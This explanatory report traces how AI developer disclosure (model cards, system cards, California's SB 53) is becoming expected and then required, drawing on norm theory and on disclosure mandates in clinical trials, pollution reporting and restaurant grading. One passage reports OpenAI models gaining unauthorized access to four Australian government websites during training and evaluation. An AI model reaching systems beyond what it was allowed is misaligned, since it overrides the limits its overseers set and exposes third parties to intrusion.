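# AI transparency and disclosure: from voluntary practice to legal duty

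## What AI disclosure is, and how to tell whether it is expected

AI disclosure means that companies that build AI models publish facts about them, or report those facts to a government, a customer or an outside tester. On 9 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called this "reckless", and xAI did not reply when a reporter asked whether a report existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

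Developers began to document their models voluntarily around 2018, and the European Union and California now require some of that documentation by law. But no law in the United States required a safety report from xAI in July 2025, so Marks's complaint makes sense only if developers already owed the public one for some other reason. He appealed to the practice of other major AI labs. It is hard to establish whether those labs share such an expectation, and how strong it is, because companies publish for many reasons and critics can claim a custom that barely exists.

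### What developers disclose, and to whom

AI disclosure covers roughly six kinds of facts. Training data means the text, images and other material a model learned from, and where the developer got them. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, which is a rough proxy for how capable the model is. Capabilities are what the model can do. Risk tests, which developers call evaluations, check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it acts against instructions. Safeguards are measures that limit such harm, including refusals and restrictions on access. Incidents are cases where something goes wrong despite the safeguards.

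Companies have more reason to reveal some of these facts than others. Revealing impressive capabilities is a form of advertising. For example, xAI launched Grok 4 with a livestream full of benchmark scores (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). But revealing training data or incidents can lead to lawsuits. A company may therefore disclose one kind of fact but not another, and people may expect disclosure of only some kinds.

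Developers put these facts into several types of document. Two of the types below come from SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The law defines frontier models as foundation models (large general models that others can build on) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Document | What it contains | Usual addressee |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short standard account of what a trained model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails | The public, and businesses that build on the model |
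| System card | A longer report, usually out at release, on a model or product's capabilities, risk tests and safeguards | The public |
| Safety framework (in SB 53, a frontier AI framework) | The developer's policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds | The public |
| Transparency report | The document that SB 53 requires when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
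| Incident report | An account of a serious failure or misuse; under SB 53, developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services | A regulator or an affected government |

People use these names more loosely than the table suggests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published for a later model, calls itself a "model card" in its introduction. It covers malicious use, loss of control, and capabilities that could be used for harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of people.

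The addressee is the party that receives a disclosure, such as the public, a regulator, a business customer or an outside evaluator. The same fact can be suitable for one addressee and not for another. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which a group of developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, signatories may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They are still supposed to share the detail with their home governments, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a gap in a public document means that the developer told nobody or that it told a government.

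### Norms, habits, pledges and laws

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a political science article on how states come to accept rules such as the ban on land mines, defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". "Appropriate" here means that people who hold the norm think one ought to follow it and disapprove of those who don't. A disclosure norm is then a shared expectation that AI developers will publish or report certain facts about their models, and will explain why if they don't.

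A habit is something developers commonly do without a sense that they ought to. They often announce benchmark scores when they launch a model, for example, but a company that left them out would puzzle its customers more than offend anyone. A pledge binds only the named parties that made it. xAI did not join the companies that promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on their major releases, though it did sign the Seoul commitments. A norm, where one exists, also applies to developers that signed nothing. A law applies whether or not anyone thinks it is right, and a state enforces it.

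Critics of AI companies do not always distinguish between these. Marks held xAI to the conduct of its peers. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers held Google DeepMind to the commitments it signed at Seoul when they objected in August 2025 to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Their letter is good evidence that people expect companies to keep their promises, but weaker evidence that people expect disclosure itself, because the same lawmakers might not have criticized a company that never signed.

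### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, advocates whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that some conduct is right or wrong. Many norms never get past this stage, but if enough important actors agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which others adopt it quickly because they want to belong, to look legitimate and to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to spread to twenty countries, and then some forty-eight more adopted it within twenty years.

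During the emergence of a disclosure norm, researchers and campaigners would argue for documentation and a few developers would try it, while the rest would feel no need to explain why they didn't. In a cascade, developers that used to publish nothing would start because their competitors had, and people would ask why a report was missing. After internalization, developers would publish the documents with each release and nobody would remark on it. People might still argue about what belongs in a system card, but hardly about whether there should be one.

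The theory is about states, and some of it transfers badly to companies. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. In 1930 that meant about twenty governments. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a third of them is two or three, too few for the threshold to mean much. The idea of a critical state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, transfers better. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the countries that make them. By that standard the critical developers are those with the most capable models, and if one of them disclosed nothing, excellent model cards from a dozen small firms would not make up for it. A norm can still spread without unanimous support, as the land-mine norm did although the United States refused to join the treaty.

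They also say that professions contribute to internalization, because professional training teaches people what to value as well as how to do things. AI safety researchers might come to play that role. The complaints about Grok 4 came from individual researchers at rival labs, speaking in their own names.

### Five tests

Five questions help to show whether a disclosure norm exists and how strong it is.

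1. How many developers disclose?
2. Do they disclose on time and in full?
3. When a developer does not disclose, does it offer an excuse, or does it deny that it owed anyone a disclosure?
4. Do others criticize or punish it?
5. Does the rule hold when disclosure is costly?

None of these signs is enough alone to show that disclosure is expected. Finnemore and Sikkink rightly insist on measuring a norm separately from the behavior it is meant to explain. Otherwise, "developers publish because there is a norm" means only that developers publish because they publish. Numbers and timing describe behavior. Excuses and criticism help show whether people think developers owe disclosure, and what developers give up by disclosing helps to distinguish a norm from convenience.

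Estimates of how common disclosure is depend heavily on what one counts. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis accepted only specific results for a named model, so a general statement that a model had passed safety tests did not qualify, and the companies may have run tests in private. Counting by release also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. Even so, 31 out of 857 is far from a general practice. If American developers do share a disclosure norm, it seems not to extend to these firms, but norms can differ by region. SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure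 for American developers, so the size of the contrast is unknown.

The SemiAnalysis count is also a reason to be careful about what insiders call customary. After the Grok 4 release, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as labs that publish system or model cards, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. DeepSeek is one of the nine developers in the count. Barak may well be right about DeepSeek's best-known models, but a few prominent documents can make a practice look more common than it is.

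Timing matters because a report published weeks after a release can't help people who had to decide in those weeks whether to use the model. Only nine of the 857 Chinese releases had safety results available at or before launch. Completeness is harder to judge. Selective disclosure means publishing some of the expected information but omitting parts that matter for judging risk. According to Nolan, Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results.

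The weight of criticism depends on who makes it and what they risk by making it. Barak and Marks work for xAI's competitors, which gives them a motive, and Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment for that reason. PauseAI, an activist group, released the lawmakers' letter. Criticism is easy to make in any case, so a lost contract, a fine, or a rebuke from someone who normally takes the company's side would be stronger evidence of how seriously others take the expectation.

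A developer with reassuring test results and time to spare loses little by publishing them. Disclosure is harder when it would delay a release, embarrass the company or invite a lawsuit. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI models gained unauthorized access to four Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI notified Australia in September by emailing a public mailbox, and apologized at the end of that month, after the prime minister had made the matter public, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company thus disclosed damaging information about three months late and through an odd channel. Yet it also said that it should have handled its response better, which suggests it thought it had some obligation to Australia. The episode also shows that a document tied to a model's public release can miss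 what happens while the model is still inside the company.

Pledges seem to have weakened under similar pressure. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that the largest companies had diluted key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The finding concerns safety commitments in general, so it bears on disclosure only indirectly.

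### Why an excuse can confirm a rule

International law gives us reason to think that a company can make excuses for a missing report and still accept that it has a duty to report. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice had to judge American actions that included laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. An American reservation kept the court from applying the UN Charter and other multilateral treaties, so it had to work out what customary international law required. Customary law has no founding text and rests on what states generally do, together with their belief that the law obliges them to do it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. But states had intervened in one another's affairs many times, so perhaps no customary rule prohibited it.

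The Court did not accept this. It held that a customary rule requires only that states mostly follow it and generally treat departures from it as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. It added that when a state appears to violate a rule but defends itself by citing an exception the rule already contains, this strengthens the rule, even if the defense fails on the facts. The United States had done this by claiming to act in collective self-defense, an accepted exception to the ban on force, rather than asserting a new legal right to intervene. If it had asserted such a right and other states had agreed in principle, the rule might have started to change.

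Finnemore and Sikkink make a similar point about land mines. The United States kept explaining why it needed them in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if it had not recognized a norm against them.

This reasoning helps distinguish between replies that can all sound evasive. When Google had no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson said one was "forthcoming", conceding that a card was due. Fortune reported that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI was claiming an exemption, with some basis, because the White House pledge covered only releases more powerful than the state of the art. Google's plan to issue its fuller report "once per model family" is closer to a new rule. If other developers adopted it, the expectation would shrink even though no one had denied it. A developer would be denying the expectation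 outright if it said it owed the public no safety report at all.

The comparison with a court case is limited, because a state before judges has to make legal arguments, whereas a company spokesperson needs only a phrase that ends the conversation. An excuse shows that the speaker expects the audience to believe in the rule, but the speaker may not believe in it. The Court addressed a version of this problem when it held that states' declared recognition of a rule is not enough unless their practice confirms it. An excuse should therefore count for less as evidence of a norm each time a developer repeats it, and a "forthcoming" report that is never published should count as evidence against the norm.

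### Laws and silent compliance

A statute that requires disclosure is, on its own, weak evidence that disclosure is expected. The International Court of Justice held that a treaty rule and a customary rule remain separate even when their content is identical. A treaty rule binds states because they agreed to it, while a customary rule requires both a practice and a belief that the practice is required. Similarly, a developer that publishes a transparency report because SB 53 requires one has shown only that it obeys the law or fears the penalty. Legislators may even step in because the expectation was too weak to work. Nolan and Kahn reported that Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, argued in April 2025 that if developers kept falling short of their own commitments, lawmakers would have to impose requirements that developers could not shirk.

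Still, a law can help a norm develop by spelling out what the norm requires and what counts as a violation. Finnemore and Sikkink find that formal rules may come before a norm cascade or after it. In medicine, law and professional expectation both played a part in the registration of clinical trials. Conduct that a statute does not compel is better evidence of a norm than the statute itself. For example, a developer below the legal threshold might publish anyway, or one above it might publish more than the law requires.

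When a developer discloses without comment, it is hard to tell why, because people seldom discuss a norm they have fully internalized, and they can also follow a habit or obey a law without discussing it. xAI published its model card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, nine months after the complaints about Grok 4 and three months after SB 53 took effect. It presented its tests of dangerous capabilities as an application of its own safety framework. xAI may have been responding to critics, following the law, or trying to reassure business customers, and the card alone is not enough to tell which. A missing report that no law required would be more informative, because the developer would have to decide whether to explain the omission, and others would have to decide whether they minded.

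## Disclosure rules in other fields that became mandatory

Other industries have moved from voluntary to mandatory disclosure, and researchers have measured what followed. The fullest record comes from medicine, where clinical trials test treatments on volunteers. Researchers register a trial by entering it in a public database at the start and stating what they plan to measure. Outsiders can then notice if the researchers never publish their results or report on a different question.

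### Trials that nobody heard about

Suppose a company runs twenty trials of a drug that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one will seem to show an effect by chance. If the company publishes that trial and withholds the other nineteen, doctors who read the journals will conclude that the drug works. Selective publication can hide a drug's dangers in the same way.

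Congress took a first step in 1997 with the FDA Modernization Act, which required the government to set up a public registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The National Library of Medicine opened that registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. But the statute set no penalty for sponsors (the companies, universities or other organizations responsible for trials) that did not register their trials. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, noted that compliance with such laws was incomplete.

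The problem became widely known in June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant paroxetine. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies in children and adolescents and published only one. The unpublished results suggested that paroxetine did not help young patients and made suicidal thoughts more common. GlaxoSmithKline settled within three months for $2.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size, and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Spitzer sued under consumer fraud law because no statute required the company to publish the studies.

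### The journal editors' ultimatum

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. A trial that began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005 had to be in a public registry before the first patient joined, and sponsors had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry. The editors accepted only nonprofit registries that anyone could search for free. *The ICMJE and URM*, an article on the editors' committee, notes that ClinicalTrials.gov was at first the only one that qualified.

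The requirement worked largely because sponsors had to register a trial before enrolling patients. At that point they didn't know how the trial would turn out, so they couldn't register only the trials that would favor their drugs. Registering later didn't help, because the journals would not publish a trial that had enrolled patients before it was registered. Companies wanted papers in leading journals to persuade doctors, researchers wanted them for their careers, and registering only required filling in a form.

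Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, measured the effect in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*. The number of registered trials rose 73% in those five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Drug companies had resisted at first because they feared that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition, according to Bhatt (2008) in *Registration of clinical trials*. Most of the companies evidently decided that it would be worse if the journals refused to publish their trials.

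Some of the jump was a backlog, because the September deadline also applied to trials that had started earlier. In the Japanese registry, registrations peaked around the deadline and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Entries also varied in quality. Of the 2,670 studies that companies registered during the five months Zarin studied, 76% had an entry for the primary outcome (the main thing a trial sets out to measure), and some of those entries were too vague to hold a company to.

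The editors did in a few months what a federal statute had failed to do in years. It is less clear that sponsors came to think they owed the public a record, because a sponsor could register just to avoid being refused publication.

### A legal duty to report results

Registering a trial makes its existence public, but not its results. Congress addressed this gap in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors of covered trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data for the primary outcome. Sponsors must report participants, outcomes, statistical tests and any harms in standard tables (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, can fine sponsors that don't comply up to $10,000 a day.

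The law took another decade to become workable. The government released the detailed rule in September 2016, and it took effect in January 2017. The act excludes the earliest stage of drug testing, small feasibility studies of devices, and trials without a link to the United States or to a product that the FDA regulates. By one estimate, it covers a little under a quarter of trials. Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency* therefore overstated the requirement when it said researchers would have to report "all clinical trials". In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

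DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, researchers at Oxford, measured compliance in a 2020 *Lancet* paper. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of the 4,209 trials due to report, and had done so on time for 40.9%. Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018, and the FDA had not fined anyone.

Figures from 2026 show a smaller share of trials with missing results, but not how many sponsors met the deadline. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The two figures differ partly because the FDA must check each trial's files to establish whether the law applies. Both are lower than the 36% in the *Lancet* count, but the share of missing results can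 fall as old trials slowly report, even if new ones are as late as ever. *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an article from the magazine Undark reprinted by the Good Men Project, gives 59% as the share of trials that missed the deadline. This matches the 2020 count and may be the same figure.

*FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* offers better evidence of progress. Its author, Tidmarsh, who directed the FDA's drug center, co-wrote a 2025 study that found reporting had improved after the 2017 rule, especially for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many trials still did not comply. He also described research in which large companies did better than academic medical centers, probably because they have departments dedicated to these filings.

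This finding complicates the usual story about motive. When the FDA released its 2026 figures, its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some have, as the paroxetine case suggests. In universities, however, TranspariMED sees less deliberate concealment than neglect: nobody's career depends on posting the results of a failed trial. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found just this pattern in 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Summaries reached the registry for 46% of the trials and journal articles appeared for 69%. The researchers were willing to publish, but many skipped the place where the public could look results up in a common format. (The law did not cover all of these trials.)

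### Thirteen years of warnings

The FDA's first enforcement step is a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can issue and publish a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor then has 30 days to correct the violation before it risks a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices. In July 2026, the notices and penalties page in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* section also listed eight formal notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

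Formal notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. The first went to Acceleron Pharma in 2021 over a cancer drug it had abandoned. Acceleron had published the trial results behind a journal's paywall in 2019, but added them to the public registry only after the FDA threatened to fine it, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Ocugen, which had not reported a failed trial of an eye drug, met the 30-day deadline in its notice. When the FDA had sent only five notices, the campaign group UAEM called them "highly successful in yielding compliance". It petitioned the agency to publish the pre-notices as well, arguing that publicity would make enforcement more effective, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024).

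On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper approach, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Some of them may not have known that they had a duty to report results. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thought that the agency should simply start fining people. Nicholas DeVito, the lead researcher on the *Lancet* study, welcomed the reminders but worried that they would be a one-off. Europe's drug regulator had sent similar emails without any legal power to enforce reporting, and reporting rates rose substantially, according to Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*. That article argues for reminders, so it is not a neutral source, but the result makes sense if most missing reports come from neglect, though reminders will do little about sponsors that are hiding bad results.

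Outsiders did most of the monitoring in the meantime. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued that statements of principle needed to be backed by public audits and accountability for individuals. His group at Oxford then built the tracker that TranspariMED cites. Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the tracker's home page, explains that the group built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The site lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days overdue, and totals the fines the government could have imposed, which exceeded $120 billion by 2026.

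The study of British universities suggests that not many sponsors report results where no law makes them, and so that they haven't come to regard reporting as something they ought to do. As of October 2020, thirty leading universities had not posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 1,464 trials that World Health Organization guidance recommended reporting there but no American, British or EU rule required them to. These made up about 90% of all the trials in the study. The universities may have published many of those results in journals, but the WHO's recommendation had little force by itself.

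### Whether registration changed what trials report

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence that registration changed published results. It covers the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

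One explanation is that researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. A heart trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure, and with enough of them, at least one will usually appear to improve. Researchers could no longer choose this way once they had to name the primary outcome in advance. In line with this, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which researchers might once have presented as the main result.

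Still, the study only compares two periods, and much else changed around 2000. Patients in later trials were already taking better drugs, so a new treatment had less room to improve on their care. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives, since industry funding did not predict the result and the share of trials that used a placebo stayed about the same. But the registry opened in 2000, so registration and date overlap almost completely, and 55 trials are too few to separate their effects. The fall is probably too large to be chance, but how much of it registration caused is unknown.

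Registration lets outsiders compare a paper with its plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over several weeks. All five had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report each planned outcome and declare any change. The reports of the 67 trials omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. The team found that 58 of the papers needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each, and the journals printed 23 of the letters.

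So the editors who had enforced registration effectively did much less to ensure that it served its purpose. Checking that a paper has a registration number takes seconds, whereas comparing its outcomes with the registry entry takes hours and can embarrass the journal. In a companion paper on the researchers' replies, Goldacre and colleagues found that many misunderstood the rules, and that some argued that readers should trust them instead of holding them to reporting guidelines. The researchers who asked for trust came closer to denying that they owed readers an account than those who accepted that there were rules but misunderstood them.

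### Toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires factories above a certain size to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, but it doesn't limit those releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant.

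Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the data was first published, in June 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries did. Total reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

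Researchers dispute how much of that fall was real. Factories mostly estimate their releases and can change how they do it. *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) traced some of the largest reductions to changes in how plants classified or calculated their waste. Plants that drop just below the reporting threshold also disappear from the data, so their releases appear to have fallen to zero. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the readings did not always fall when plants reported large drops. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some emissions even without the disclosure rule.

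Pollution probably fell, but by less than the inventory suggests. The dispute was possible only because the EPA had monitors that measured pollution independently of the factories' reports.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene letter grade to display at the entrance, after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers began to favor restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. The grade cards became a standard example of disclosure that works, because customers see them when choosing where to eat and can read them in a second.

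*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined the health effects of restaurant grades using more years of hospital data. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell back across southern California, including in counties that had not changed their grading. The health benefit of the grades largely disappears once the analysis accounts for this.

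Their re-analysis measures illness and does not show whether customers paid attention to the cards. The rise in scores is also ambiguous, because inspectors can be generous when a single point separates an A from a B. Ho found in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade was little help in choosing between them.

### A European mandate cut back

Since 2018, about 11,000 large companies in the European Union have had to publish a report on matters such as their environmental impact and treatment of workers. Investors complained that they could not compare the reports because companies largely chose what to include. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was meant to fix this. It would have extended the duty to about 50,000 companies and required them to follow detailed common standards and have an outside auditor check their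 reports.

The first companies reported under the new rules in 2025. By then political priorities had shifted toward competitiveness, and in February 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt about 80% of the companies covered. The EU first delayed the deadlines for companies that had not yet started reporting. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to keep the duty only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, a narrower group than the Commission had proposed.

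Many companies had already spent money preparing, and some investors argued against deep cuts. But most of the 50,000 companies had never filed a report, so few people could miss their reports, which suggests that a mandate can be cut back before anyone relies on it.

### The conditions that mattered

Fung, Graham and Weil compared disclosure policies across many industries in *Full Disclosure* (2007), and their theory fits most of this history. They argue that disclosure works only if people receive the information when they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and choose differently because of it. The discloser must then notice the change and have a reason to improve. They also explain that such policies tend to decay because the burden falls on a few organizations that can lobby, while the benefit is spread over many people who can't easily do so. A policy is more likely to survive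 when organized users defend it. Restaurant grades were one of their success stories, so the later re-analysis weakens that example more than the theory.

The cases point to four conditions.

| Rule | A gatekeeper who can refuse something of value | Standard format | Public record of who is late | Users who act on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' rule on trial registration | Yes: journals reject the paper | Yes, though early entries were often vague | Yes: registration dates are public | Editors at once, auditors later |
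| US law on trial results | Weak: NIH can withhold grants, and the FDA has not fined anyone | Yes: standard tables | Yes, thanks mainly to outside trackers | Researchers and some doctors |
| Toxics Release Inventory | No | Yes, but plants choose how to estimate | Partial: plants below the threshold vanish | Investors, journalists and neighbors |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Yes: the county can close a restaurant | Yes: one letter | Yes: a missing card is visible | Diners |
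| EU sustainability reporting | Weak | Yes, after 2022 | Partial | Investors, though the mandate shrank early |

Gatekeepers seem to have mattered most for getting people to disclose at all. Registration under the 1997 law was patchy, then jumped when journals could reject a paper for lacking it. The threat of enormous fines produced only moderate compliance because nobody expected to pay them. But gatekeepers tend to enforce whatever is easy to see, as the editors did with registration numbers. Ensuring the disclosures were accurate took a separate check, from the Oxford auditors or the EPA's air monitors.

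For AI, the most directly comparable condition is the public record of lateness. Model release dates are public, so anyone can count the days until a system card appears, as the Oxford tracker does for trials. A developer's safety framework also resembles a trial's registered plan, because it commits the developer to certain tests before the results are known, and outsiders can compare it with the system card, as COMPare compared trial plans with published results. A standard format is harder to copy, because medicine has settled ways to count deaths and heart attacks, while AI developers still largely choose their own risk tests. The nearest equivalents of the journals are large customers, cloud platforms and government buyers, which could refuse a model that comes without a report. California's SB 53 relies on state penalties, so it is closer to the FDA's position than to the journal editors',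 and its effect will depend on whether developers expect the state to impose them.

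## 2018 to 2022: model cards, datasheets and the first system cards

The researchers who first proposed standard documents for AI, in 2018, were worried about reuse. A programmer could take a model trained by strangers, or rent one from a cloud company, and build it into a hiring or policing product without learning its intended use or whom it worked badly on. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that the documentation supplied with models, if any, contained very little about either.

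People usually discovered the failures once a product was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software did not detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women, as Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) recount in *Datasheets for Datasets*.

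### Datasheets for data

Gebru and her co-authors borrowed their idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wanted every dataset used to train or test a model to have one too. Their questions fall into seven groups: why the dataset was made and who funded it, what it contains, how the data was collected, how it was cleaned and labeled, what it should be used for, how it is distributed, and who maintains it.

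"Datasheets for Datasets" asked dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. It also opposed filling in the answers automatically, because the questions were meant to make creators think.

A datasheet can show that a collection of faces includes few darker-skinned women, which warns a buyer that a model trained on it may fail on them, but it can't show how any particular model will behave. Gebru and colleagues also wrote that they did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, so readers have to trust the creator. More recently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet. An organization that enforced this would be acting much like the journal editors who refused to publish unregistered trials.

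### Model cards

Gebru was also among the nine people, most of them at Google, who proposed model cards. A model card describes a model in one or two pages, divided into nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer records | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, its version and type | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
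| Intended use | Suitable purposes and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Gender and age group |
| Metrics | Which measures of error the developer chose, and why | Four error rates, including false positives and false negatives |
| Evaluation data | The data behind the test results | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
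| Training data | The same for the training data, where the developer can disclose it | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by gender, by age, and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | What the tests left out | No results by race or skin type |

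When the detector labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. That error hardly matters in an app that picks out cheerful photos, but it could matter in other uses. Readers can judge whether it does only if the card lists both the error and the intended use.

Mitchell and colleagues' second card covered the first and fifth versions of a program that rates how toxic online comments are. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", which users had already noticed, and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues thought that requiring developers to write a card for every launch might help them find such problems before users did.

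### What a single score hides

Suppose a company tests a gender classifier on 1,000 photographs and it gets 59 of them wrong. The company can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.1%. A model card would break the same test down by group. (The numbers are invented, except that the 33% matches the worst rate in Buolamwini and Gebru's tests.)

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
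| Lighter-skinned men | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |

The overall score looks good because half the photographs show the group the classifier handles best. If a customer's users were divided equally among the four groups, the error rate would be about 11%, nearly twice the advertised figure.

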